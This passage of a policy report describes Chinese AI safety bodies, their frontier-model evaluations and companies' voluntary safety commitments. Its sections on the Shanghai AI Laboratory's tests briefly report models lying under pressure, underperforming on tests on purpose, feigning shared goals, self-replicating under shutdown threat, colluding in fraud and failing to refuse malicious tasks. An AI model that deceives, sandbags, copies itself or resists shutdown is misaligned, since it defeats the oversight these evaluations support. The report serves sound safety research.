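If the company published anyway, officials might struggle to track where the model went. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models and track their spread. According to AI Safety in China, they want a permanent assessment centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would work together. They would also sort models into three tiers according to their abilities and how widely they could spread. The model in this case would probably belong in the top tier, which covers highly capable models that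 would pose serious threats in the hands of malicious users. The government may itself introduce different rules for different levels of risk, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

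## Do its member institutions test frontier models, and what happens to the results?

Several of the association's members test advanced AI models, but in their own names rather than the association's. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities, CAICT runs a regular testing programme for Chinese companies, and Tsinghua University is developing evaluation tools. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University credited new benchmarks to "the Tsinghua team" even in its account of the association's July 2026 workshop.

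The two largest programmes also grew out of work that predates the association, and both would probably exist without it. CAICT launched its benchmark in April 2024, ten months before the Paris summit, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory proposed warning lines for AI that July.

Outside tests matter in China because developers publish few of their own. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. It found no major Chinese developer that had released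 a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

### How the Shanghai framework grades risk

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, which is not a member of the association. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, though it is describing its own work. The framework gives developers guidance on identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing models against those thresholds and reducing the risks they find.

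A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, a concrete way in which events could lead to that outcome. To place a model against these lines, testers consider what it can do, who or what might turn that ability into harm, and the conditions in which people use it. The first report to apply the framework, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), uses three zones:

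- green, for models that developers can release routinely while continuing to monitor them;
- yellow, for models that need stronger safeguards and a controlled release;
- red, for models whose development or release should stop until the developer has reduced the risk.

The zone a model is placed in depends partly on the testers' judgement about people and circumstances, so two careful teams could disagree about the same model. For example, a model might find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure as reliably as a trained biologist. The risk may be manageable if only vetted researchers can use the model and its developer watches for suspicious requests, but the same test score is much more worrying if anyone can download the model and remove its refusals.

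In November 2026, Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.ai addressed the problem of downloadable models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that developers should set more cautious warning levels for models whose weights they plan to publish, because they cannot monitor the users or take the model back. It also adds society's ability to withstand the harm as a fourth consideration. The paper accompanies a second version of the Shanghai framework, with lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

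More cautious levels would affect most of the Chinese models the laboratory has examined, because all eight in its 2025 report were open, as were six of the eight in its February 2026 report. However, the framework is only guidance, so if the laboratory put a model in the red zone, the developer would still decide whether to stop.

### Eighteen models in 2025

For the 2025 report, the laboratory tested eight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba and ten from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. It first measured their general ability on 12 standard benchmarks in subjects such as coding and mathematics, then tested them in seven areas of risk. It updated five of these areas in February 2026.

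| Risk area | What the testers looked for | Result in July 2025 | New in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into servers; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 more complex scenarios |
| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge; refusals | Most models possibly in the yellow zone | No update |
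| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer models; a training method to resist persuasion |
| Deception | Lying under pressure; doing badly in tests on purpose | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Dishonesty caused by flawed training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pretending to share the developers' goals | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that change their own memory and tools |
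| Self-replication | Copying themselves to other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying under threat of shutdown |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone given | No update |

The report's main result was that no model crossed a red line, but this is less reassuring for biology and chemistry than for the other areas. In those two areas, the laboratory said only that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and that a firmer answer would need detailed study of how an attack might happen. A model can do well on questions about laboratory procedures without being much use to a novice in a lab, and these tests could not determine whether the models would help one.

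The laboratory gave no zone for collusion because the danger comes from many agents acting together, so it can't be measured by one model's ability. It also found that newer models had gradually declining safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. The zones don't show this trend, as none of these models had yet crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

The timing of the tests limits what anyone could do with the results. The laboratory chose from models that were already available, and 13 of the 18 were open. DeepSeek's R1-0528, for example, is named for its release date of 28 May, six weeks before testing ended on 10 July. For an open model in the yellow zone, the recommendation of "controlled deployment" came too late, because people had already downloaded the weights.

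### The 2026 update

The laboratory's later report gives more detail about how models fail. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), dated 15 February, evaluates 13 models. Eight come from six Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu), and the other five come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It omits DeepSeek, which had two models in the first report. Neither report evaluates a model that the laboratory trained itself, so the laboratory avoided grading its own work, but its own models went without this test.

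To test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, the researchers gave them hacking challenges on an isolated computer system. A model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by, for example, breaking codes or attacking a website. Models that reasoned better generally did better. They solved easy and moderate problems quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex analysis of unfamiliar software. They also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at finding their own errors and changing approach. A separate test now has 32 environments in which a model must carry out an attack on its own.

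This ceiling has probably risen since. Testing ended on 31 January 2026, before the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed Washington. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Zhipu expected China to have a comparable model before the end of 2026, while the American think tank IAPS estimated February 2027. The finding that models give up on long attacks needs to be retested with each new generation.

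The work on deception will probably date more slowly. Liu and colleagues found that training models on data with 1 to 5 per cent flawed examples was enough to make them dishonest on unrelated subjects. A company could therefore damage a sound open model by accident while adapting it for an ordinary use such as customer service. Reducing the share of flawed examples improved honesty only slightly.

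The researchers also studied agents that keep memories of past work and write their own tools. Over time, these agents can learn unsafe shortcuts, or make a dangerous tool and reuse it. Reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. The team was more encouraged by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents did not seem to become less safe by interacting with each other.

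Unlike the first report, the second also includes attempts to fix some of the problems it identifies. Liu and colleagues had one AI system attack software while another repaired it, and report that this led to more successful repairs. They also trained models to resist manipulation, which cut the measured shift in the models' opinions by up to 62 per cent without reducing their general ability. Developers could use these methods without waiting for a regulator, but there is no public evidence that any has done so because of the report.

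It is harder to say whether the models became more dangerous between the two reports. The 2026 overview table no longer gives a risk zone for each test, and neither the abstract nor the introduction states whether any model crossed a line. The models and several tests also changed. Developers looking for weaknesses may learn more from the second report, but officials comparing Chinese models with the previous year's would find the first report's zones easier to use.

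### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT's programme is closer to industry. Its original AI Safety Benchmark covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in particular applications. Some early topics had little to do with ordinary product faults. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, gives "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity" as examples from April 2024.

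The results CAICT published in 2025 were narrower. Its update for the first quarter covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. All 15 models in the published results hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time. Ding at first concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but corrected himself in a later issue of ChinAI because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of models that write code.

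Those coding tests, released in July 2025, covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the 15 high risk, nine medium risk and three low risk, and put one in its safest category, "controllable risk". The range of ratings helps buyers compare models. But insecure code and factual errors are only a small part of what could go wrong with a frontier model.

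CAICT also reported that, in a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. R1 writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so a filter that checks only the final answer could miss this material. Another Chinese reasoning model, which CAICT did not name, produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to trick it.

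Version 2.0 of the benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, brought CAICT much closer to the Shanghai laboratory's concerns. A new "frontier safety" dimension covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Other additions cover AI agents and sectors such as energy, finance and transport. The release came less than seven months after Yu Xiaohui's warning at the association's Shanghai session and showed that his organisation intended to measure dangerous misuse.

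The first results published after the update covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse an unsafe or malicious task. A test that checked only what a model writes would have rated them too favourably. AI Safety in China noted in spring 2026 that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would run the rest and publish the results. China's best-known official benchmark now included dangerous misuse and loss of control, but CAICT had not yet published systematic results for them.

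### What a poor result costs

CAICT planned to examine registered models in June and July for its first round of tests in 2026, then issue certificates and publicise the results. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance helps CAICT persuade companies to join. The system depends heavily on companies volunteering, and one that expects a bad result has good reason not to take part.

Companies that take part risk little embarrassment because most results are anonymous. The names of the three developers in the coding tests were public, but Ding's summary in ChinAI does not name the two high-risk models. Anonymity probably helps CAICT recruit companies, but it also prevents hospitals and banks from using the results to avoid the worst models.

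Neither ChinAI nor AI Safety in China describes any penalty for a poor result, such as a fine, a compulsory retest or a delay to the model's release. A company might fail to get a certificate, which could matter when it bids for a contract. But CAICT has no evident power to order a company to act on a poor result, although its parent ministry regulates industry.

The tests that Chinese law requires work very differently. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that in 2023 some companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out their first rules and approvals for generative AI. The process is now more like registration, but companies must still run tests and submit the results. Most of the testing still concerns political and social content, so a company can get into more trouble for a chatbot's answer about a banned subject than for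 a high-risk grade from CAICT.

Some findings can lead to repairs even when there is no penalty. CAICT worked with researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University to disclose one of the security flaws in the AI agent OpenClaw and publish a patch. Researchers at Peking University, another member, found a fault that could trap DeepSeek's R1 in endless reasoning. One prompt that triggered it was a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree. Researchers can describe faults like these precisely and developers have an obvious interest in fixing them, but a model's knowledge of dangerous biology is harder to remove.

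### New tools at Tsinghua and in Shanghai

Less was made public about the Tsinghua work than about either of these programmes. Andrew Yao told the July 2026 workshop about his team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models, and his deputy Xu Wei gave a separate presentation on benchmarking. The Institute for AI International Governance's account of the talks gives no model names, scores or error rates, so readers cannot judge from it how well the tools work.

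Automation could help researchers keep up with new models. The nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count released 857 models in less than six years, far more than a few researchers could examine by hand. Software can put thousands of questions to a new model overnight, grade the answers and repeat the process after each update. But an automated grader can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and it may miss a danger it wasn't designed to detect. At the workshop, Yao called for evaluations that others can reproduce, which would be a good standard for judging his own team's tools.

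Tsinghua's ties to Zhipu also give it a conflict of interest. A favourable result for a Zhipu model would be more convincing if Tsinghua published its test methods and let another laboratory repeat the tests.

At the same meeting, Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented the laboratory's Safety Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for grading organisations. Such schemes usually have levels that run from improvised to well-established practices. An assessor might ask whether a company has a safety team, tests its products before release and knows what to do after an accident. The workshop account does not describe the levels or name any company the laboratory has graded.

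This scheme may have a better chance of affecting companies than the laboratory's test reports. In April 2026 TC260, the standards committee whose AI safety working group Zhou chairs, listed "AI security capability maturity assessment" among its priorities for the year, according to AI Safety in China. No source shows that the committee will adopt his laboratory's scheme, but if it did, regulators and customers could start asking companies for their grades. But a company with excellent procedures can still release a dangerous model, so maturity grades would need to be used alongside tests of the models themselves.

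### Two programmes outside the association

Membership in the association does not reliably show who does the work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of frontier risks published in February 2026, comes mainly from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is not a member. But 18 of the paper's 21 listed contributors, including the Beijing institute's director, Zeng Yi, also list an affiliation with the Institute of Automation, which is a member. The association could therefore present the benchmark as a member's work, and the city of Beijing could present it as the work of its own safety institute. Because it is a research benchmark, it does not oblige any developer to act on a bad result.

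It is clearer who owns Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, though Concordia also helped write the Shanghai framework. The platform tracks models over time, which one-off reports do poorly. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents the platform's 2025 findings, reported that the highest risk index so far had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control.

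These figures describe the worst model to date, so they can never fall, and a single reckless release can raise them even if every other developer improves. The trends for individual model families are more informative. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low risk, while risk in the DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax families rose early and then declined. This suggests that Chinese developers were able to make their models safer as well as more powerful.

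The findings became more mixed in 2026. In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July. By 12 August, AI Safety in China was reporting that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models are one likely reason for the rise, but changes in the tests may also have contributed, since Concordia had introduced the new version less than a month earlier. The figure therefore does not establish a severalfold increase in real danger.

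### Access, depth, names and consequences

The programmes differ most in how they treat developers. The Shanghai laboratory names the models it tests but has no evident power over their developers, while CAICT has closer ties to the companies and usually keeps them anonymous.

| Programme | Access before release | Depth of testing | Named results | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
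| Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports | None known; it selected models already available | Seven risk areas, including simulated attacks and self-replication | Yes | None known; the framework is guidance |
| CAICT's benchmark | No known case, though companies can register | Broad design; published tests mostly on hallucination, code and agents | Rarely | A certificate; no known penalty |
| Tsinghua's evaluation tools | No information | No results in the July 2026 account | None known | None known |
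| Shanghai's maturity model | Does not apply; it grades organisations | No levels described in the July 2026 account | None known | None known; a future standard is possible |
| Concordia's monitor | None known | Four risk areas, with repeated reports | Yes, at least by model family | None known |

The Shanghai reports and the Concordia monitor have no legal force, but they have some influence because they name models publicly. A journalist can ask a company about a bad result, and a foreign customer can choose another model, but this works only if people read the results and care about them.

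The lack of early access is the more serious gap. American and British testers can see some models before release through agreements with developers, but there is no public evidence that any of these Chinese programmes has a similar arrangement. Some may have undisclosed access, especially CAICT, which deals with companies regularly. CNA reported in September 2026 that China had not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea that Anthropic supports. China relies instead on duties for developers, standards, security assessments and outside testing.

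Some of the association's experts contributed to a report that recommends more. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists Xue Lan and Wei Kai among its contributors, alongside staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. For harms that could spread widely and be hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down. The writing group's conclusions do not commit the contributors' employers.

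China would not be unusual in finding this difficult. The same report examined 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and checking whether developers comply. China has a practical advantage because its developers are already used to submitting test results to the government. Sheehan thought this system left Beijing well placed to respond if it came to see AI-enabled cyberattacks as a threat comparable to forbidden content. Regulators could add dangerous-capability tests to what companies already submit, and CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory would be obvious sources for those tests.

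## What have Chinese AI companies promised under its name?

By January 2026, 22 Chinese companies had voluntarily promised to set up safety teams, test their AI models before release and tell the public about possible risks. They made these promises through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the consortium that works with CAICT. The association's members endorsed a revised version under its name in July 2025. Both versions resemble an international pledge from the Seoul summit of May 2024, but neither requires a company to say in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release.

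### The Seoul pledge

Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among them, joining Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. The Group of Seven major economies, the European Union, Singapore, Australia and South Korea backed the commitments with a broader declaration, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft*.

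Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models. Each also promised to stop developing or deploying a model if it could not reduce a severe and "intolerable" risk, SecurityWeek reported. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, stressed that companies "including from China and the UAE" had accepted this condition, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

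Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies put off setting risk thresholds until the next summit, in France. They may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that in those cases they should still tell governments and other trusted bodies more than they tell the public.

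Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, later joined the international pledge. 01.AI was on the list of signatories by 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign, so the pledge never covered some of China's most important developers.

### Seventeen companies sign at home

Many more Chinese companies joined the domestic commitments than the Seoul pledge. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which CAICT had drafted. The 17 included all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul pledge, as well as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

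The English list of signatories translates DeepSeek's name as "DeepQuest" and gives MiniMax as "Xiyu", so both are easy to miss. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was the only one of the six Chinese companies in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 tests that had not signed.

The 2024 text has six commitments and the 2025 revision has seven. The first five are essentially the same in both.

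| Subject | What companies promise in the 2025 version | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams and risk management | Name a person responsible for safety; manage risks throughout a model's life; protect open-source releases | Where to set their "risk baselines"; which protections to use |
| Testing | Attack their own models to find weaknesses before each release or update | Which dangers to look for; what counts as a failure |
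| Data | Detect harmful material planted in training data; encrypt business data and control access to it | Which technical measures to use |
| Infrastructure | Monitor software and hardware; practise break-ins; prepare for accidents | Whether to tell anyone outside the company about an accident |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and possible risks | How much detail to give; whether to publish test results |
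| Frontier risks | Research frontier safety; assess and prevent misuse in dangerous settings | Which misuse and which settings to consider |
| International cooperation | Join global discussions, share methods and teach AI skills | Whom to work with and how often |

The commitments on data and infrastructure are the most specific, probably because companies already know a lot about protecting data and computer systems. The commitment on safety teams is less demanding than it looks. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how companies manage AI safety, observes that large companies usually put AI safety in one business unit, which then struggles to coordinate the rest of the company. Such a unit would satisfy the commitment even if it had no power to delay a product.

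### What changed in July 2025?

The revised version, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, came out at the association's Shanghai plenary. Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT and is the AIIA's secretary-general, presented it alongside representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. CAICT's statement, republished by the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025), says that members of the association launched the framework and that CAICT led the work.

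The association therefore provided the occasion and its members' endorsement. CAICT and the AIIA wrote the original promises, recruited the companies and handled the follow-up. The passage on the framework's release in CAICT's report six months later credits CAICT with leading the work and does not mention the association.

The revision was partly for foreign readers. Its English introduction says that such promises help to gain "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese version mentions only society's trust. The new seventh commitment, on international exchange, is the closest to the association's purpose.

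The most important change was to the commitment on frontier risks. In 2024, companies had promised to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The new version drops these topics and refers instead to the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI noted that the new text puts slightly more emphasis on frontier safety but does not define the risks.

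The promises became stronger on misuse, but they lost the only phrase that came close to describing a loss of human control. This may have been unintentional, as CAICT might have wanted general language that would not date as quickly as a list of technologies. But Yu warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse at the same session, so the people behind the framework had specific dangers in mind and left them out. As written, the promises allow a company to choose financial fraud as its high-risk scenario and never test whether its model helps people make pathogens.

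### What must a company do about a dangerous model?

Suppose a company tests a new model a week before release and finds that it can break into hospital computer systems without human help. Under the Seoul pledge, the company should already have published a threshold for this kind of risk and a plan for what to do if a model crosses it. If its safeguards could not reduce the risk enough, the company would have to hold the model back.

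Under the Chinese framework, the company should have carried out the test. It should also have a procedure for responding to the results and warn the public about possible risks. But it could release the model with a warning and still claim to have kept its promises, because none of the seven commitments requires a company to stop.

The closest thing to a threshold in the Chinese text is the "risk baseline", a minimum standard that each company sets for itself. Baselines should be "realistic" in the English version and fit actual needs in the Chinese. A strict company could treat its baseline as a condition for release, while another could set one that covers only leaks of personal data.

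CAICT evidently understands the difference between limits on frontier risks and other company rules. In its report, it uses OpenAI to illustrate how a company should decide which frontier risks are acceptable. It describes OpenAI as grading risks on four levels and releasing only models at the lower levels. Its example of a Chinese company setting limits is Alibaba, whose rules cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

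The omission is also awkward for the association because the English version of its Paris initiative called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Five months later, its members did not ask Chinese companies for such thresholds when they had the chance.

Only Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax have accepted the stricter duty, by signing the Seoul pledge. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledge, though it called compliance elsewhere "patchy" too. Zhipu has since come closest, by producing a risk framework with Concordia AI in November 2026 for developers that publish their models' weights. The framework is advice to developers in general. As of November 2026, there is no public evidence that Zhipu has adopted it as binding policy, or that 01.AI or MiniMax has published a safety framework of its own.

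### Did DeepSeek drop out?

AI Frontiers also wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". This seems to conflict with the account from Concordia AI, which reported that five companies had joined the original 17 by July 2025 and did not mention any company leaving. The five were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE.

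DeepSeek almost certainly did not withdraw. In January 2026 CAICT reported 22 signatories, citing the website where it and the AIIA record the promises. That total equals the original 17 plus the five newcomers.

The confusion probably comes from the term "second round". CAICT's figure of 22 refers to the December 2024 commitments, and CAICT gives no separate figure for the July 2025 framework. The framework's accompanying statement mentions "signatory companies" but does not list any. There is no public evidence that companies signed the new version separately. AI Frontiers may have meant that DeepSeek took no part in the July launch, or that it did not report on its safety practices that month.

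This evidence does not show that DeepSeek either refused to accept the new language on frontier misuse or promised to follow it. The same is true of the other 16 original signatories, because the promises they are known to have signed are the six from 2024.

### Who checks whether companies keep their promises?

CAICT began following up within months. According to Concordia AI, it asked the signatories to send details of their safety work by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their risk assessment methods and cited OpenAI and Anthropic policies as examples to follow.

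In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing, and CAICT and the AIIA published 43 practices on the website. CAICT says these cover team structures, risk baselines, methods for attacking models in tests, and emergency plans. The practices follow the six original commitments, so none covers the new promise of international cooperation.

The 43 practices come from 18 companies, fewer than three each on average, although one entry may describe several companies. Concordia AI found the entries "relatively generic", with little detail about what any particular company did. Outsiders learn very little, for example, from a statement that a company tests its models for weaknesses. They would need to know how long the testers had, which dangers they looked for and whether a bad result had ever delayed a release.

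As of November 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone has checked whether these disclosures are true. CAICT named testing and verification among its next steps in July 2025, but in its January 2026 report it still described them as something the industry could do in future, perhaps with help from outside organisations. Part of the difficulty is technical, since CAICT says that Chinese testers have not agreed on common methods and that their results are hard to compare.

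CAICT might not be the best organisation to expose a broken promise. It depends on companies to volunteer information, and its report thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their help. Some companies probably disclosed more because of those relationships, but the relationships also give CAICT a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies.

Outsiders can check some promises without the companies' help. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises that developers made to the American government in 2023. They wrote detailed criteria for each promise and checked the companies' public disclosures against them. Researchers could do the same for the Chinese commitments, but there is no public evidence that anyone has.

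The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, tracks DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud business, but it measures them against the Seoul pledge. It separates companies that have only published a safety framework from those that have largely put one into practice. For its highest rating, it relies on the company's own answers to a survey, so this independent check still depends partly on trusting the companies.

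SemiAnalysis found few published safety tests from Chinese developers. The developers could still have kept their promise to test by testing every model in private, but publishing so few tests is less consistent with their promise to be open about each model's possible risks.

### The agent commitments of February 2026

According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on AI agent safety in early February 2026, again under the AIIA's leadership. This was about six months after CAICT dropped agents from the frontier commitment. The newsletter does not name the companies or describe what they promised, so it is hard to judge whether the new text goes further than the old one. There is no public evidence that the association took part.

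The timing was good, because the industry ministry warned about the agent OpenClaw on 5 February. The AIIA then concentrated on cloud companies, which many people use to run OpenClaw. It collected examples of good practice from them and ran security tests. This was more practical than asking for general promises, because a cloud company can change its default settings for thousands of users at once.

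At the AIIA's plenary meeting on 3 February, a senior industry ministry official called for stronger self-regulation, and Yu listed it among the alliance's five priorities for the year, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). The AIIA had 1,439 member organisations by then, so only a small fraction had signed either set of promises, though most members probably do not build large models.

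Other Chinese bodies also have companies sign pledges. In July 2026 the China Internet Association, which is unrelated to the China AI Safety and Development Association, released a pact on how AI agents handle personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine were among the first 31 signatories, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). A company like Tencent now has several overlapping promises to keep, so a new signature is weaker evidence of its priorities than the first one was.

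### What are the promises worth?

The case for voluntary promises is that they spread ideas before governments are ready to make rules. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, January 2025) saw the Chinese commitments as a sign that the Chinese and Western industries were converging, and suggested that American and Chinese companies could use the coming Paris summit to agree on safety measures. Companies that already use similar language about testing and risk would find such an agreement easier to negotiate.

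The promises can also help people inside a company. A safety manager who wants two more weeks of testing can point out that the company has publicly promised to test before release. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions the commitments of the 17 Chinese companies, so a signatory that ignored them would now risk some embarrassment abroad.

The case against the commitments is that signing them requires almost nothing of a company. It chooses its own baselines, describes its own practices and faces no stated penalty if it falls short. Some of the promises also repeat Chinese law, which already requires security assessments for many public AI services. The seventh commitment includes teaching the public about AI, which a company selling AI products would probably want to do anyway.

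On the evidence so far, the sceptics are right that the commitments have demanded little. The 18 companies that reported to CAICT had to do some paperwork, but no signatory is known to have delayed a model because of the commitments. They could become more demanding if CAICT turns them into standards. It has started work on an industry standard for AI risk management which, much like the first commitment, covers how companies organise safety work and control risks. Customers could then ask a supplier to prove that it meets the standard. But unless CAICT adds a threshold for dangerous abilities, a company could meet the standard and still release a model that its own testers thought was unsafe.

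## Has the association changed Chinese policy or company practice?

As of November 2026, there is no public evidence that the association, acting as a body, has changed a Chinese rule or persuaded a company to hold back a model. The voluntary commitments its members endorsed in July 2025 are the only domestic safety measure known to carry its name. Chinese policy has still changed, and one leading developer has delayed a release for safety reasons. People connected with the association contributed to some of this, so their influence is hard to separate from the association's.

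### Three readings of its role

On one reading, the association is mainly a way for China to take part in international talks. Singer and colleagues call it "a passport to important conversations" for the party leadership. Caroline Meinhardt and Graham Webster, in DigiChina's early account, also saw it as an attempt to gain a place in those talks. The best reason to believe this is that the government gave the association little to work with. China could join discussions of frontier risk without imposing new duties on its developers, just as DeepSeek's success had made them more valuable. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping in the weeks after the company released R1.

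The newsletter Geopolitechs was even more sceptical. In September 2025, it argued that academic debates about AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policymaking, and predicted that the new world AI cooperation organisation would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation now exists, but the association was still hosting British and American guests two days after the new organisation's founding ceremony, so it had not been completely replaced.

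Another reading is that the association strengthens the scientists' position. Singer and colleagues argue that it gives a small group of experts a platform that "legitimizes their authentic concern" about frontier risks. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi had warned about human extinction before 2025, but only as individuals. An official who found such warnings alarmist could ignore a professor more easily than a leading figure in a body that speaks for China abroad. Contact with foreign institutes might also help the experts at home, since they return with information that ministries want.

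MIRI was similarly hopeful in its July 2026 memo, which collected Chinese statements about AI governance as promising signals, though a list of statements can't show who prompted them. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* described people inside the Chinese system who are "working to platform these issues". The speaker's example was Zhou Bowen's work on technical standards, which is outside the association.

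That example fits the last reading better. On this view, the association represents abroad the work that other bodies do in China, and it shares people with them. AI Frontiers lists Zhou and Wei Kai among the association's leaders, and both have more power in their other jobs. Singer and colleagues lean this way, saying that the association's real impact will probably come through its members. Sheehan's advice to American officials in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* also fits. He recommends the industry ministry, the parent of two of the association's members, for talks on industry standards, and the Foreign Ministry for talks on multilateral governance.

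The Carnegie researchers hold parts of all three views, which can all be true but lead to different expectations. If the association is only a pass, little should change at home. If it has given the scientists real standing, officials should take up their concerns after February 2025, and there should be some evidence that the association contributed. If the members do the work, change should come through them and would probably have come without the association.

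### The Politburo session and Xi's warnings

In April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI, its second on the subject. According to Singer and colleagues, the official readout warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. They thought a recent speech by Xi suggested the association's group "may be influencing the thinking of China's leadership".

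The leadership's wish for risk warning does resemble the association's earlier call, in Paris, for early warning about dangerous systems. But the party had set the goal of an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, seven months before the association existed. Chinese officials would also want monitoring, warning and emergency response for floods or epidemics, so they did not need AI scientists to suggest them. There is no public evidence that the association briefed the Politburo or supplied any of the wording.

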